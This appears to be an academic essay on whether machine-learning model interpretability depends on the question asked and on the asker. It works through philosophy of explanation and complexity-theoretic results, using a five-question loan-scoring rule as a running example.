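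*The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (online 2022) goes further, arguing that the plain and contrastive readings of a why-question can and should coincide. If so, van Fraassen's set of alternatives may be unnecessary. The claim that interpretability depends on the question would be unaffected, because it requires only that people can ask different questions about a model, whether or not each question contains an implicit "rather than".

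### Whether anything can explain anything

Van Fraassen's definition appears to allow absurd explanations. Kitcher and Salmon object in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987) that he puts no limits on the relevance relation. Without them, any truth can be the only explanation of any other truth in some context.

A case is easy to construct from two truths, "grass is green" and "the bank refused B". The topic is "the bank refused B", the contrast class contains the refusal and an acceptance, and R is defined as the relation that "grass is green" alone bears to that topic and contrast class. "Because grass is green" is then, by definition, the only possible answer to the question of why the bank refused B. It would do badly on van Fraassen's tests, since it doesn't favour refusal over acceptance, but it would have no competitors.

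Kitcher and Salmon give the example of someone who asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day of that year, and who wants an answer in terms of the influence of the stars. A true description of the positions of the planets could be such an answer, and astrological theory might even imply the date. Kitcher and Salmon think people should reject the question because astral influence is not a genuine relevance relation.

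The objection also matters for models. If a bank could choose the relevance relation, it could count as relevant only the facts it was willing to disclose, and any model would then be interpretable with respect to the resulting question.

Lloyd and Anderson (1993) reply in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* that Kitcher and Salmon misread van Fraassen, and they credit Alan Richardson with this point. Van Fraassen says elsewhere in his book that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science determines which factors are candidates, and the context only selects among them. Since astrology is not accepted science, van Fraassen can reject the Kennedy question too.

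Kitcher and Salmon think that van Fraassen would have to give up too much to accept such a limit. He holds that science aims only at theories that fit the observable facts, so he doesn't want theories to have a further objective virtue of being explanatory. Lloyd and Anderson reply that people can tell which relations are objective only through their theories. They accept the consequence that someone with no scientific grounds for ruling out astral influence ought not to reject the Kennedy question.

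People who want to explain models can avoid most of this dispute. For example, a bank can find out whether B's postcode affects the score by changing the postcode and running the model again.

### What would have happened otherwise

James Woodward's 2003 account of causal explanation provides a suitable limit on the relevance relation in van Fraassen's theory. Woodward holds that an explanation must help people answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A fact would then be relevant to a topic only if the topic depends on it. The context can still determine which of these facts someone wants to hear about.

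This rules out the colour of grass, which makes no difference to the loan. It also handles the flagpole case, since a taller pole would have cast a longer shadow, but lengthening the shadow with a lamp would not make the pole taller. Sometimes an outcome depends only on a combination of facts. An applicant who answered "no" to all five questions would still be refused after changing any one answer, so an explanation of that refusal has to cover several answers together.

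*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) gives some independent support for treating dependence as the fixed part. It argues that if "why" and "because" convey relations of dependence, typically causal ones, then the way people converse explains several features that earlier formal theories built in.

Woodward holds that only certain changes, which he calls interventions, reveal that one thing depends on another. An intervention on a factor must change that factor and override whatever normally determines it. It may affect the outcome only through that factor, and it must be independent of anything that affects the outcome by another route.

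Changing B's income entry from "no" to "yes" on the application form meets these conditions, and B's score rises to 7. A change in B's life might not meet them. Suppose B leaves commission work for a salaried job with a new employer. B now has a stable income, but no longer has a steady job because the new one starts with probation, and the move has used up B's savings. B scores 3 for income and 1 for the guarantor, a total of 4, so the bank refuses B again. "What if B had a stable income?" can therefore be a question about the form or about B's life, and the two questions have opposite answers. Running the model again with the changed entry answers only the question about the form.

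Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, applies a version of Woodward's account to machine learning. He thinks a model is, strictly speaking, a mathematical object, so its inputs don't cause its outputs, even though running it on a computer is a causal process. The output still depends on the input, and the function the model computes depends on the training data and procedure. Woodward's conditions still apply if "depends on" replaces "causes".

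People can therefore ask why a model computes one function and not another. Buijsman's example is face recognition that was much less accurate for people with darker skin. Someone might ask why the gap was so large rather than much smaller. It was large because most of the faces in the training data had light skin, and it shrank considerably after developers made the data more representative. Like B's question about the points for savings, this question is about where the function came from.

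Removing causes from the account brings back the flagpole problem. Software can calculate the smallest change to an input that would produce a desired output, so people can also reason from the output back to the input. Yet they want the input to explain the output. Buijsman suggests that the order of the steps determines which explains the other. The data have to exist before training, and the model has to receive the input before it produces an output. Overwriting the output doesn't change the input.

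Buijsman admits that this doesn't work for every explanation, because some facts about models follow from constraints that apply to all models. Suppose that 80% of the applicants in one group would repay a loan and 60% of those in another. In both groups, a bank's rule approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not. It then approves 76% of the first group and 62% of the second. The approval rates have to differ unless the repayment rates are equal or the rule is no better than a lottery at picking out people who will repay. Someone who asks why the rule approves different shares of the two groups, despite having the same error rates in both, needs this algebra and the repayment rates. The steps by which the rule reaches a decision don't explain the difference. Buijsman concludes that explanations of models get their direction from more than one source.

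### Letting the user specify the explanation

Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, turn van Fraassen's theory into a method for designing software. They propose that the user first specify the relevance relation, meaning the kind of reason that would count as an explanation. The developer then has to build a program that takes the model and an input and produces an explanation of that kind for the output, or show that no such program is feasible. Naik and Turán note that developers usually start instead with a familiar type of simple model, such as a decision tree, and use it to explain a complicated one.

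In one of Naik and Turán's examples, a neural network classifies molecules represented as graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. An existing method explains each classification by finding a small part of the graph that was especially important to it. This suits a chemist who thinks in terms of substructures. But suppose the network classifies graphs by their radius. A graph has a radius of 2 or less if some central point is at most two lines away from every other point. No small part of a large graph can show this. A good explanation has to cover every point, for instance by showing a tree of short paths from the centre. Naik and Turán adapted the existing method to produce such a tree for a graph with 10 points and 15 lines. They could choose the right kind of explanation because they knew that the user cared about the radius.

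This is a small test on artificial data, and Naik and Turán don't expect the approach to work everywhere. They recommend it for science, medicine and forensic work, where users have a rough idea of what they would accept as an explanation. Someone refused a loan may have no such idea, and is unlikely to be able to give the bank's developers a specification.

### Interpretable explanations and interpretable systems

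Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, uses "interpretable" only for explanations. He calls an explanation interpretable if the person affected by a decision can understand it, and notes that interpretability in this sense is not a property of a system. He is concerned with explanations that help people judge whether a decision was justified, so in van Fraassen's terms he has fixed the relevance relation in advance. He argues that an explanation in terms of something like beliefs and goals is often enough for that judgement if it also tracks the system's behaviour.

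Zerilli still ranks systems, using other words. He calls all of them "tractable", because they carry out definite calculations. Simple linear models, long rule lists and random forests (large collections of decision trees) are also "intelligible", because people can inspect how they work. Of these, only the simple linear models are "fathomable", his word for what Lipton calls simulatable. Deep networks are neither intelligible nor fathomable. So a defender of the rival view could accept everything Zerilli says about explanations and apply the word "interpretable" to his ranking. He defines interpretability as a property of explanations, but that doesn't show that systems lack the kind of property the rival view describes.

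*Explanation for Whom?* (2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, points out that a developer and a regulator can both read the same chart of important features carefully and still disagree about whether it explains anything. Researchers judge such charts by how faithful, sparse and stable they are. These qualities concern how the chart relates to the model and reveal little about whether it answers the reader's question.

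The paper recommends "hospitable" records, which give a clearly marked answer to each of several legitimate questions about a case, all drawn from the same decision. The record should also show where the answers diverge. B's case shows why this could help. The past default helps explain why the bank refused B rather than accepting B, but not why it refused B rather than the neighbour. A notice that gave one "main reason" would hide this difference. Someone still has to decide which questions are legitimate, and a bank would have an interest in keeping the list short.

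### When someone understands the whole function

The best objection to the view builds on Räz's remark about global explanations. Anyone who understands a global explanation can already answer every question about how the output would have changed. The loan rule has only 32 possible sets of answers, so a person could work out the decision for each with a pencil. For that person, the rule is interpretable with respect to every question Q about its decisions, so adding "with respect to Q" seems pointless, and it would be natural to call the rule interpretable without qualification.

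People who hold the view can accept this. To them, calling the loan rule interpretable without qualification means that it is interpretable with respect to a whole range of questions, which may be true of very small models. That range still doesn't include why the bank chose these weights.

Larger models are harder to describe in this way. A network's weights also imply the answer to every question about its outputs, but people can work out only some of those answers. They can easily find the output for one input by running the network, but finding out whether it would ever refuse an applicant with a stable income could mean checking an enormous number of cases. Interpretability therefore depends on whether a person can work out the answer from the model, rather than on whether the model implies it, and that depends partly on what the person already knows.

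## The view that interpretability depends on who is asking and why

Suppose again that the bank relabels the columns of its loan rule V1 to V5. B and one of the bank's analysts both look at the rule and at the row of ones and zeros that records B's answers, and want to know why the bank refused B rather than accepting B. The analyst knows that V1 stands for a stable income and V3 for no past default, so she can answer in seconds. B can see that a 1 in either column would have been enough, but doesn't know what the columns mean.

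The model and the question are the same for both people, so B must have failed because of a difference between them. Some philosophers and computer scientists therefore add a person to the relation. They would say that M is interpretable to S with respect to Q, where S is a person or group.

People differ in what they know, what they can do, how much time they have and what they want the model for. Writers who hold this view usually discuss abilities and purposes together, but a difference in purpose may just be a difference in the question asked.

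### Opacity relative to a person and a time

In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, defined a process as epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, calls this the earliest and most frequently cited definition of epistemic opacity. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, takes an element to be something like a step in turning the input into the output, and counts it as relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another step or the output.

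By this definition, the relabelled rule is opaque to B but not to the analyst, and it would stop being opaque to B once the analyst shared the list of labels. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) applies the definition to machine-learned models, which have too many weights for anyone to follow how training adjusts them.

Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of its relevant elements. Zednik reads this as a practical impossibility, one that depends on X's time, money and computing power, so better tools could make some of these processes less opaque. Even essential opacity is relative to an agent. Greif notes that Humphreys considered kinds of science that people could not follow but AI systems could.

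The definition doesn't allow for degrees, so someone who is missing one relevant step out of a thousand is in the same position as someone who is missing all of them. Greif mentions Beisbart's later version, on which a process is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise. But that version refers to humans in general, so it no longer distinguishes B from the analyst.

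Knowing every step of a program may also not be enough to understand it. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, points out that checking a long program line by line could take more than a lifetime, and that even someone who finished might not see how the steps work together. The pseudo-random number generator is a small example of the same problem, since its code is short but its output is unpredictable.

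### Skill in using a model

In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2005), the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks hold that a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, a physicist who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. On their account, whether a theory is intelligible depends on both the theory and the skills that scientists of the time have learned for using it.

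An experienced loan officer may have this skill with the loan rule. She sees at a glance that the bank accepts anyone with a stable income and a steady job, and refuses anyone with a past default and no stable income. A new clerk has to add up the points each time. Both know all five weights, so they differ under De Regt and Dieks's definition but not under Humphreys's.

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that developers should aim for understanding instead of explanations in the traditional sense, which have to be true. He cites De Regt and Dieks for the idea that understanding requires counterfactual thinking. He thinks nobody can give a wholly true explanation of a deep network's decision, but a simplified model of the network can still help people understand it. Similarly, a subway map distorts distances but has to show the right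 lines, stations and intersections.

How much to simplify a model depends on its users' background knowledge, expertise and available time. Páez notes that novices in science are expected to become experts, whereas nobody expects a parole officer who uses a risk score to become a computer scientist. But he rejects a "purely subjective sense of explanation" and doesn't think an explanation is good just because users like it. He wants simplified models to be as faithful as possible, with their limitations fully disclosed.

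### Different purposes

Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, use "intelligible" to cover "interpretable", "explainable" and "understandable". They describe three kinds of intelligibility and argue that it matters only so far as it helps people reach their goals, and is therefore not a property of models in isolation.

People affected by a decision can change, at most, the system's inputs, so they need to know how changing the inputs would change the output. This is called difference-making intelligibility, and it doesn't require knowing how the system works inside. For example, someone can know that a system computes x² − y² without knowing whether it squares both numbers and subtracts, or multiplies x + y by x − y.

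Users need function-based intelligibility, which means knowing what the system is for and when it works well. A loan officer, for example, might need to know that the bank designed its rule for personal loans and never tested it on business loans.

Engineers need causal-process intelligibility. They have to know enough about the architecture, parameters and internal states to change the system. Zhou and Danks thought that the methods of 2020 almost never made deep networks intelligible in this way, but that running test queries could make them intelligible in the difference-making sense. If so, the same network can be intelligible to an applicant and unintelligible to the engineer who maintains it.

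Páez doubts that test queries provide much understanding. He says people who change inputs and watch outputs can form only weakly supported generalisations, and that real counterfactual reasoning requires knowledge of how the model works. This seems too strict in B's case. If the bank changes B's income entry and runs the model again, the result shows what would have happened to B, and B doesn't need to generalise from it. But Páez's doubt is reasonable for a regulator who tests a large network on a thousand applicants and wants to know how it will treat the next million.

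### What there is to know about a program

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what people might know about a computer system, and argues that people can have any one without the others. She considers only the opacity that skilled people face, and sets aside secrecy and lack of training.

Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out. Climate modellers can lose it by adding kludges, local fixes that make the code work but have no theoretical justification.

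Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same model with two standard cosmology packages, and the comparison uncovered coding errors that the field had not known about.

Run transparency is knowledge of how a program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. For example, cosmic rays can corrupt the data in balloon-borne telescopes, which nobody could discover by reading the code. Creel also includes biased data under run transparency. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crimes, a risk score based on arrests will carry over the bias, even if nothing is wrong with the algorithm or the code.

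For the loan rule, functional transparency means knowing the five weights and the threshold. Structural transparency means knowing, for instance, that one part of the program turns the form into ones and zeros and another part adds up the points. Suppose a scanner misses the tick that records Applicant A's clean record, so A scores 3 instead of 5 and the bank refuses the loan. A developer who understood the rule and the code perfectly would still need the record of that run to find out why.

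Creel's medical example shows that the kind of transparency people need depends on their work. Software can give a short list of symptoms that led a diagnostic system to diagnose flu. She thinks a doctor can use that list but would find a step-by-step record of the system's calculations useless, while the engineers who maintain the system could use the record to find some kinds of error.

### Matching people to questions

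Zednik works out who needs what using a scheme that David Marr developed to study vision and published in 1982. Marr distinguished three levels of analysis. The computational level covers what a system does and why, the algorithmic level covers how it does it, and the implementational level covers where in the physical machinery it happens.

Zednik applies these levels to the people around a loan-risk system. The bank teller who types in the data asks what the system does, since he needs to know which entries it accepts and which output to pass on. The employee who makes the decision asks a why-question, because she has to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk. The applicant and the regulator also ask why-questions, by which Zednik means questions about how the system's inputs and outputs correspond to things outside it, such as a person's actual income. He concludes that many people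 need to look at the world outside the system rather than at its inner workings. Developers mainly ask how the system works, and sometimes where.

One of his examples shows that someone can know what a network computes without knowing how. In 2018 Hupkes and colleagues studied neural networks that evaluate expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). A network could work out the innermost bracket first and hold the value −1 after reading the 3. Or it could keep a running total, flipping the signs as it removed the brackets, and hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 at the same point. Both methods end with −1, so nobody can tell from the answer which one the network uses. The researchers trained a second network to read the intermediate value from the first one's internal activity, and the results fitted the running total better. A developer who wants to correct the network's mistakes may need to know which method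 it uses, but someone who only wants the answer does not.

On the loan rule, three people might need the following.

| Person | Question | What the person needs | Marr's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant B | Why did the bank refuse me rather than accept me? | The meaning of the five questions, B's own answers, and the fact that a stable income or a clean record would have been enough | Computational |
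| Developer | How does the program get from the form to the decision, and what must I change to alter it? | The weights, the threshold and the code that applies them | Algorithmic, sometimes implementational |
| Regulator | Does the rule put one group at an unfair disadvantage? | The decisions and repayment records of many applicants, and which group each belongs to | Computational |

The regulator's questions are the hardest to answer from the rule alone. Even with all five weights, the regulator would not know whether steady jobs are rarer in one group than in the other, or whether they predict repayment equally well in both.

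### Whether this makes interpretability subjective

If interpretability depends on the person, it may seem that a model is interpretable whenever someone feels she understands it. A bank could then send applicants a reassuring notice, ask whether they understood the decision, and call its model interpretable if most said yes. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) themselves say that whether a model serves its user's purpose is "much more subjective" than whether it agrees with existing knowledge.

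A feeling of understanding is a poor guide to actual understanding. In one experiment in *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026), listeners rated a form of artificially stretched speech as more intelligible than the baseline on average (8.18 against 7.63), even though the stretching made them get more words wrong.

The same experiment helps to answer the objection. The researchers could show that the listeners were mistaken because how intelligible something is to a listener differs from how intelligible the listener thinks it is. A property is relational if it holds between two or more things. It is subjective, in the sense that worries critics, if believing that it holds is enough to make it hold. The readability of a clearly written letter in Greek is relational, because people who know Greek can read it and others can't. But it isn't subjective,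 because someone can believe he reads Greek and still be unable to read the letter.

Intelligibility between languages is a relation of this kind. *Measuring cross-language intelligibility between Romance languages with computational tools* (2026) notes that it is rarely symmetrical, so speakers of one language may understand a second language better than speakers of the second understand the first. The study separates inherent intelligibility, which comes from features two languages share, from acquired intelligibility, which requires some prior learning. It estimates inherent intelligibility from the languages alone, without testing speakers. Once researchers have decided whose understanding they are interested in, they can investigate much of the relation without asking anyone how well they feel they understand.

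Zhou and Danks make a similar distinction for AI systems. They are interested in "normative" intelligibility, which doesn't depend on whether someone believes a system is intelligible, and they point out that self-reports measure only that belief.

They also accept that a false statement can make a system more intelligible if it helps people reach their goals, which is harder to defend. They have in mind simplifications that are wrong only about situations the user will never face. Suppose the bank tells B, "You need a stable income to get a loan." This is false, because an applicant who meets the other four conditions scores 6 and qualifies. It may still help B, who can look for a salaried job but can't undo a past default. But if the default later drops off B's record, B will score 6 and still not apply, because of what the bank said. And if the default was recorded by mistake, B will never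 learn that correcting the record would have been enough.

The bank can't be sure in advance which of these situations B will be in, so a simplification is safe only if it gives true answers to the questions the person is likely to ask. Páez's comparison with a subway map suggests the same limit. Wrong distances don't matter to passengers who only want to know where to change trains, but they could badly mislead someone deciding whether to walk between two stations.

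### What a test would have to measure

To test whether a model is interpretable to a group of people, researchers would have to choose the group, the question and the time allowed. They would then ask the group about new cases and check the answers against what the model does. Fürnkranz and colleagues define comprehensibility this way, calling one model more comprehensible than another for a given task if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new, randomly chosen cases.

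The researchers also need to know how well people would do without the model. The loan rule accepts 16 of the 32 possible sets of answers, so someone who tossed a coin would be right about half the time. A simple measure is:

gain = share of correct answers with the model − share of correct answers without it

If applicants were right 50% of the time before seeing the points table and 95% of the time after two minutes with it, the gain would be 45 percentage points.

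The result depends on how the researchers present the cases. The version of the rule with columns V1 to V5 should hardly help people if the researchers describe each applicant in ordinary language, but if they show each applicant as a row of ones and zeros, people can add up the points just as well without knowing what the columns mean.

Accuracy in applying a model is also not always what matters. A rule that refuses everyone is perfectly comprehensible by Fürnkranz and colleagues' definition, since nobody could make a mistake in applying it. For B, a better test would be whether people can say which changes to an application would have reversed the decision. Researchers should record people's confidence separately, because someone who is confident and wrong is worse off than someone who knows she doesn't understand.

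A good test also shouldn't require people to put their understanding into words. Zhou and Danks point out that users may learn from repeated experience when to rely on a system without being able to say how they know. An interview wouldn't reveal this knowledge, but researchers could detect it by asking a loan officer to pick out the applications where she would overrule the score.

Someone still has to choose the group, the time limit and the passing score. These are policy choices, and a bank might make them to suit itself, but it can't then decide how many applicants answer correctly.

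### Whether purposes are only questions

Most of what this view says about purposes also fits the view that interpretability depends on the question. The applicant and the regulator need different facts because they ask different things. If B took a job with the regulator and investigated the bank, B would need the regulator's facts because B's question would have changed. Zhou and Danks come close to saying this, since they count anyone who wants to understand a system's inner workings as an engineer, whatever that person's job. Zednik sets aside differences in knowledge, training and preferences between people in the same role. In his framework a role mainly picks out a question, so one could state the framework in terms of questions alone.

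*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) also distinguishes between audiences. Computer scientists typically want to understand the model, while scientists in other fields often want to understand the phenomenon the model predicts, though the same person could ask about both.

The asker's abilities, however, are not part of the question. Rewording B's question as "Why did the bank refuse B, in terms that someone without the column labels can follow in two minutes?" adds a description of B but doesn't change what B wants to know. The correct answer is still that B had an unstable income and a past default, and the analyst's question has the same answer. Van Fraassen's theory likewise uses the audience's knowledge to judge answers and doesn't include it in the question.

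Those who think that only the question matters could reply that "interpretable" means interpretable to a competent person, so B's difficulty is irrelevant. This reply works well for developers, who, as Zhou and Danks note, usually have a lot of training and share much of their background knowledge. But it works badly for applicants, because the bank has to deal with whoever applies. A notice that most applicants can't follow is little use to them, even if a competent reader could follow it.

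An account of interpretability can often safely leave out who is asking when everyone has the same limitation. Greif distinguishes differences between individuals from limits on how much information a whole population can process. No developer, applicant or regulator can keep a billion weights in mind, so it doesn't matter which of them asks a question that would require this. The account has to include the person when abilities vary within the group that needs the answer, as they do among loan applicants.

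## Whether the ranking of models changes with the question

If interpretability depends on the question, one kind of model might be easier to explain than another for some questions and harder for others. Computer scientists can check this without studying people, by working out how much computation a question requires on each kind of model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) did this for decision trees, linear models and neural networks in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, to see whether mathematics supports the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. Their results largely support it, but whether trees or linear models are easier to explain depends on the question.

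### Four questions about a decision

Barceló and colleagues treat a model as a Boolean function, which takes a list of ones and zeros and returns a 1 or a 0. The loan rule is one such function, where 1 means "yes" in the input and approval in the output. They analyse four explainability queries, each of which is a question about a model and an input that must be answered with "yes", "no" or a number.

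*Minimum change required* is the question of whether changing at most k of the input's values would change the output. For B, the answer is "yes" even if k is 1, because either a stable income or a clean record alone would have changed the output.

*Check sufficient reason* tests whether a given set of the input's values is a sufficient reason, meaning that those values fix the output whatever the others are. B's unstable income and past default are a sufficient reason for the refusal, because a job, savings and a guarantor are together worth only 4 points.

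*Minimum sufficient reason* is the problem of deciding whether a sufficient reason with at most k values exists. B has a sufficient reason with two values but none with one. An applicant with an unstable income can still score 6, and an applicant with a past default can still score 7.

*Count completions* fixes some of the values and counts the ways of filling in the rest that lead to approval. If we fix only B's unstable income, there are 16 ways to fill in the other four answers, and 3 of them lead to approval. So if all sets of answers were equally common, 3 in 16 people with an unstable income would get the loan.

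### The loan rule as a tree

Drawn as a tree that asks about income first, the loan rule has ten paths, and five of them end in approval.

| Path to approval | Sets of answers it covers |
|---|---|
| Stable income, steady job | 8 |
| Stable income, no steady job, no past default | 4 |
| Stable income, no steady job, past default, savings, guarantor | 1 |
| Unstable income, steady job, no past default, savings | 2 |
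| Unstable income, steady job, no past default, no savings, guarantor | 1 |

The path at the top covers eight sets of answers because it leaves open three questions with two possible answers each. Together, the paths cover 16 of the 32 sets.

The tree makes counting easy. To find how many people with an unstable income would get the loan, we add the numbers in the last two rows and get 3. With the points table, we would have to search for combinations of 2, 2, 1 and 1 that add up to at least 5.

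The points table is better for finding out what settled B's case. B's path in the tree lists an unstable income, a steady job and a past default. A clerk who read the reason off that path would tell B that the steady job was part of it, although the job counted in B's favour. The points table shows that B lost 3 points for income and 2 for the default. That leaves at most 4 of the 9 available points, so those two facts were enough to settle the case.

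*On Explaining Decision Trees* calls such a path "explanation-redundant". Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found redundant paths in trees from textbooks, research papers and several learning programs. Even trees that were provably as small as possible had them. Izza and colleagues also give a fast algorithm that removes the unnecessary conditions, so a bank with a tree doesn't have to give B the longer list.

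### How hard a question can be

All four queries are easy for the loan rule because it is so small, but queries can become hard as models grow. A computer that checked a billion sets of answers per second would need 13 days to check every possible set for 50 questions, and about 40 trillion years for 100 questions. Complexity theory therefore sorts problems by how fast the work grows with their size, assuming the best possible method.

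PTIME (polynomial time) is the class of yes/no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Researchers usually call these problems tractable, and they use the same word for numerical problems that a computer can solve this fast.

NP contains the yes/no problems for which a "yes" is easy to check given the right evidence. If someone says that three changes to an application would make a neural network approve it, we can make the changes and run the network, even if finding them took years. coNP contains the problems for which a "no" is easy to check given the right evidence. For example, one counterexample refutes the claim that certain facts are a sufficient reason.

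The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ, also contains problems for which checking a "yes" answer may require an enormous search. For example, if someone names three input values that they say settle a network's decision, we would still have to make sure that no combination of the other values changes the output.

#P contains problems that ask how many solutions there are instead of whether there is one. Researchers believe that the hardest of these are harder than anything in Σ₂ᵖ.

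A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The comparisons that follow depend on the assumption that NP-complete problems are outside PTIME, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved, and on similar assumptions.

Barceló and colleagues use these classes to define "more interpretable", but only with respect to a query Q. One class of models is strictly more c-interpretable than another with respect to Q (the "c" stands for complexity) if answering Q is in a complexity class K₁ for the first and at least as hard as every problem in a class K₂ for the second, where K₂ contains all of K₁ and more.

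### The results

Barceló and colleagues study free binary decision diagrams rather than plain decision trees. These are like trees, except that branches can merge and no path tests the same feature twice. Every decision tree that avoids repeated tests along a path is one of these diagrams. Their linear models are perceptrons, which have a threshold like the loan rule. Their neural networks are multilayer perceptrons, the ordinary layered kind.

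| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | PTIME | PTIME | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | PTIME | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | PTIME | PTIME | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | PTIME | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Decision diagrams are easier than neural networks on every query. Perceptrons are easier than networks on three and equally hard on counting.

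Theorem 4 of "Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity" compares decision diagrams with perceptrons. The minimum change required query is tractable for both. Perceptrons are strictly more c-interpretable with respect to minimum sufficient reason, while decision diagrams are strictly more c-interpretable with respect to count completions. In this framework, which of the two is more interpretable therefore depends on the query.

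### Why trees and linear models swap places

A linear model makes it easy to find the smallest sufficient reason because each input makes a separate contribution. We rank B's answers by how much they favour refusal, then take them from the top until the points still available can't reach the threshold. The unstable income comes first with 3 points and the past default second with 2, while the other three answers favour approval. Taking the unstable income leaves 6 points available, and adding the past default leaves 4, which is too few. The same method works with 5,000 inputs.

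In a tree, the smallest sufficient reason for a refusal is the smallest set of facts that blocks every path to approval. B's unstable income blocks the three paths that require a stable income, and the past default blocks the other two. Finding the smallest set is easy with five paths, but it becomes hard in a large tree, where each fact may block different paths. Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete even for plain decision trees.

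The advantage of linear models disappears if we ask for a slightly different kind of reason. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) distinguishes a minimum sufficient reason, which is as short as possible, from a minimal one, which contains nothing superfluous. It also gives a fast method for finding a minimal reason in a tree. We start with all of the applicant's answers and go through them one by one, dropping each answer if the rest still fix the decision. Suppose an applicant answers "yes" to all five loan questions. If we drop the stable income first and savings next, we are left with the job, the clean record and the guarantor. Together they score exactly 5, so none of them is superfluous. But the stable income and the job also score 5, and that reason is shorter.

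Counting is easier for trees than for linear models. No two paths in a tree cover the same case, so we can add up the number of cases each path covers. For a linear model, we have to count the combinations of weights that reach the threshold. This is a version of the knapsack problem of counting the selections of items that fit within a weight limit.

When the weights are small whole numbers, we can count approvals quickly by going through the questions one at a time and tracking how many sets of answers produce each total. For the loan rule, 5 sets of answers score 5, another 5 score 6, 3 score 7, 2 score 8 and 1 scores 9, which makes 16 approvals. The method would still be quick for a rule with 50 questions worth up to 10 points each, because such a rule has at most 501 possible totals. But if the weights have many digits, almost every set of answers may have its own total. Barceló and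 colleagues prove that this method works for perceptrons with small weights and that the count can be approximated quickly for any perceptron. Neither result carries over to neural networks, so counting is equally hard for perceptrons and networks only when the answer must be exact and the weights are unrestricted.

A bank also cannot always avoid the problem by redrawing its linear model as a tree. Suppose it asks 41 questions, gives one point for each "yes" and requires 21 points for approval. Every path to approval must contain at least 21 "yes" answers and leaves at most 20 questions unasked, so it covers at most 2²⁰ sets of answers. The rule approves 2⁴⁰ sets, so the tree needs at least 2²⁰ paths to approval, or about a million. A method that is fast relative to the size of a tree could still be slow on one this large.

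### Why neural networks never come out ahead

Neural networks do no better than trees or linear models on any of the four queries, because a fast method of answering a query for all neural networks would also work for trees and linear models. A perceptron, which is a linear model, is a neural network with no middle layers. A computer can quickly convert a decision diagram, such as a tree, into a neural network that computes the same function and isn't much larger. This argument applies to any question about which outputs go with which inputs, but not to questions about how the model is written down.

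*Even-if Explanations* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, the question of how many of an input's values could change without changing the output. The answer matters to someone who has received a favourable decision and wants to know how much freedom it leaves. Applicant A, for instance, would have got the loan even if four of the five answers had been reversed, as long as the income was still stable. The general question is tractable for decision diagrams and perceptrons but NP-complete for neural networks.

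The ordinary complexity classes don't separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the four queries are already hard for networks with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues use a finer classification and limit the number of digits in each weight. They show that finding the minimum change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if a standard conjecture about the finer classes is true.

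### Questions about every applicant

These queries all concern one applicant at a time. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) also considers global sufficient reasons, which are sets of features that settle the decision for every possible applicant. For the loan rule, the only such set contains all five features, because each one can change the decision for some applicant. For example, having a guarantor changes the decision for an applicant whose other answers add up to 4.

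The ranking of trees and linear models reverses when the task is to find the smallest global sufficient reason, which is tractable for trees and coNP-complete for linear models. A feature can have a nonzero weight in a linear model and still never change the decision. Suppose a bank gave 4 points for a stable income, 2 each for a job, a clean record and savings, and 1 for a guarantor, and approved applicants with at least 6 points. The guarantor's point could change the decision only if the other points added up to 5, which is impossible because they are all even. With many large weights, checking whether the other features can reach the required total may take an enormous search. In a tree, it is enough to check whether any approving path and refusing path differ only in the feature in question.

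Bassan and colleagues find that the global question (explaining a whole model) is easier than the local one (explaining a single decision) for both neural networks and trees. In their comparison, only linear models follow the order people might expect, with the whole model harder to explain than a single decision.

### Scores and decisions

The answer can also depend on whether someone asks about a score or the decision based on it. Shapley values are a common way to divide responsibility for an output among the inputs. For each input, they average the difference it makes across every order in which we might learn the inputs.

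Each answer's contribution to the score under the loan rule is easy to calculate. If all sets of answers are equally common, the average score is 4.5. B's unstable income takes 1.5 points off that average and the past default takes off 1, while the job adds 1 and the savings and guarantor add 0.5 each, giving B a score of 4. We can't treat the inputs separately like this for the decision, because a guarantor's effect on it depends on whether the other answers leave the applicant one point short.

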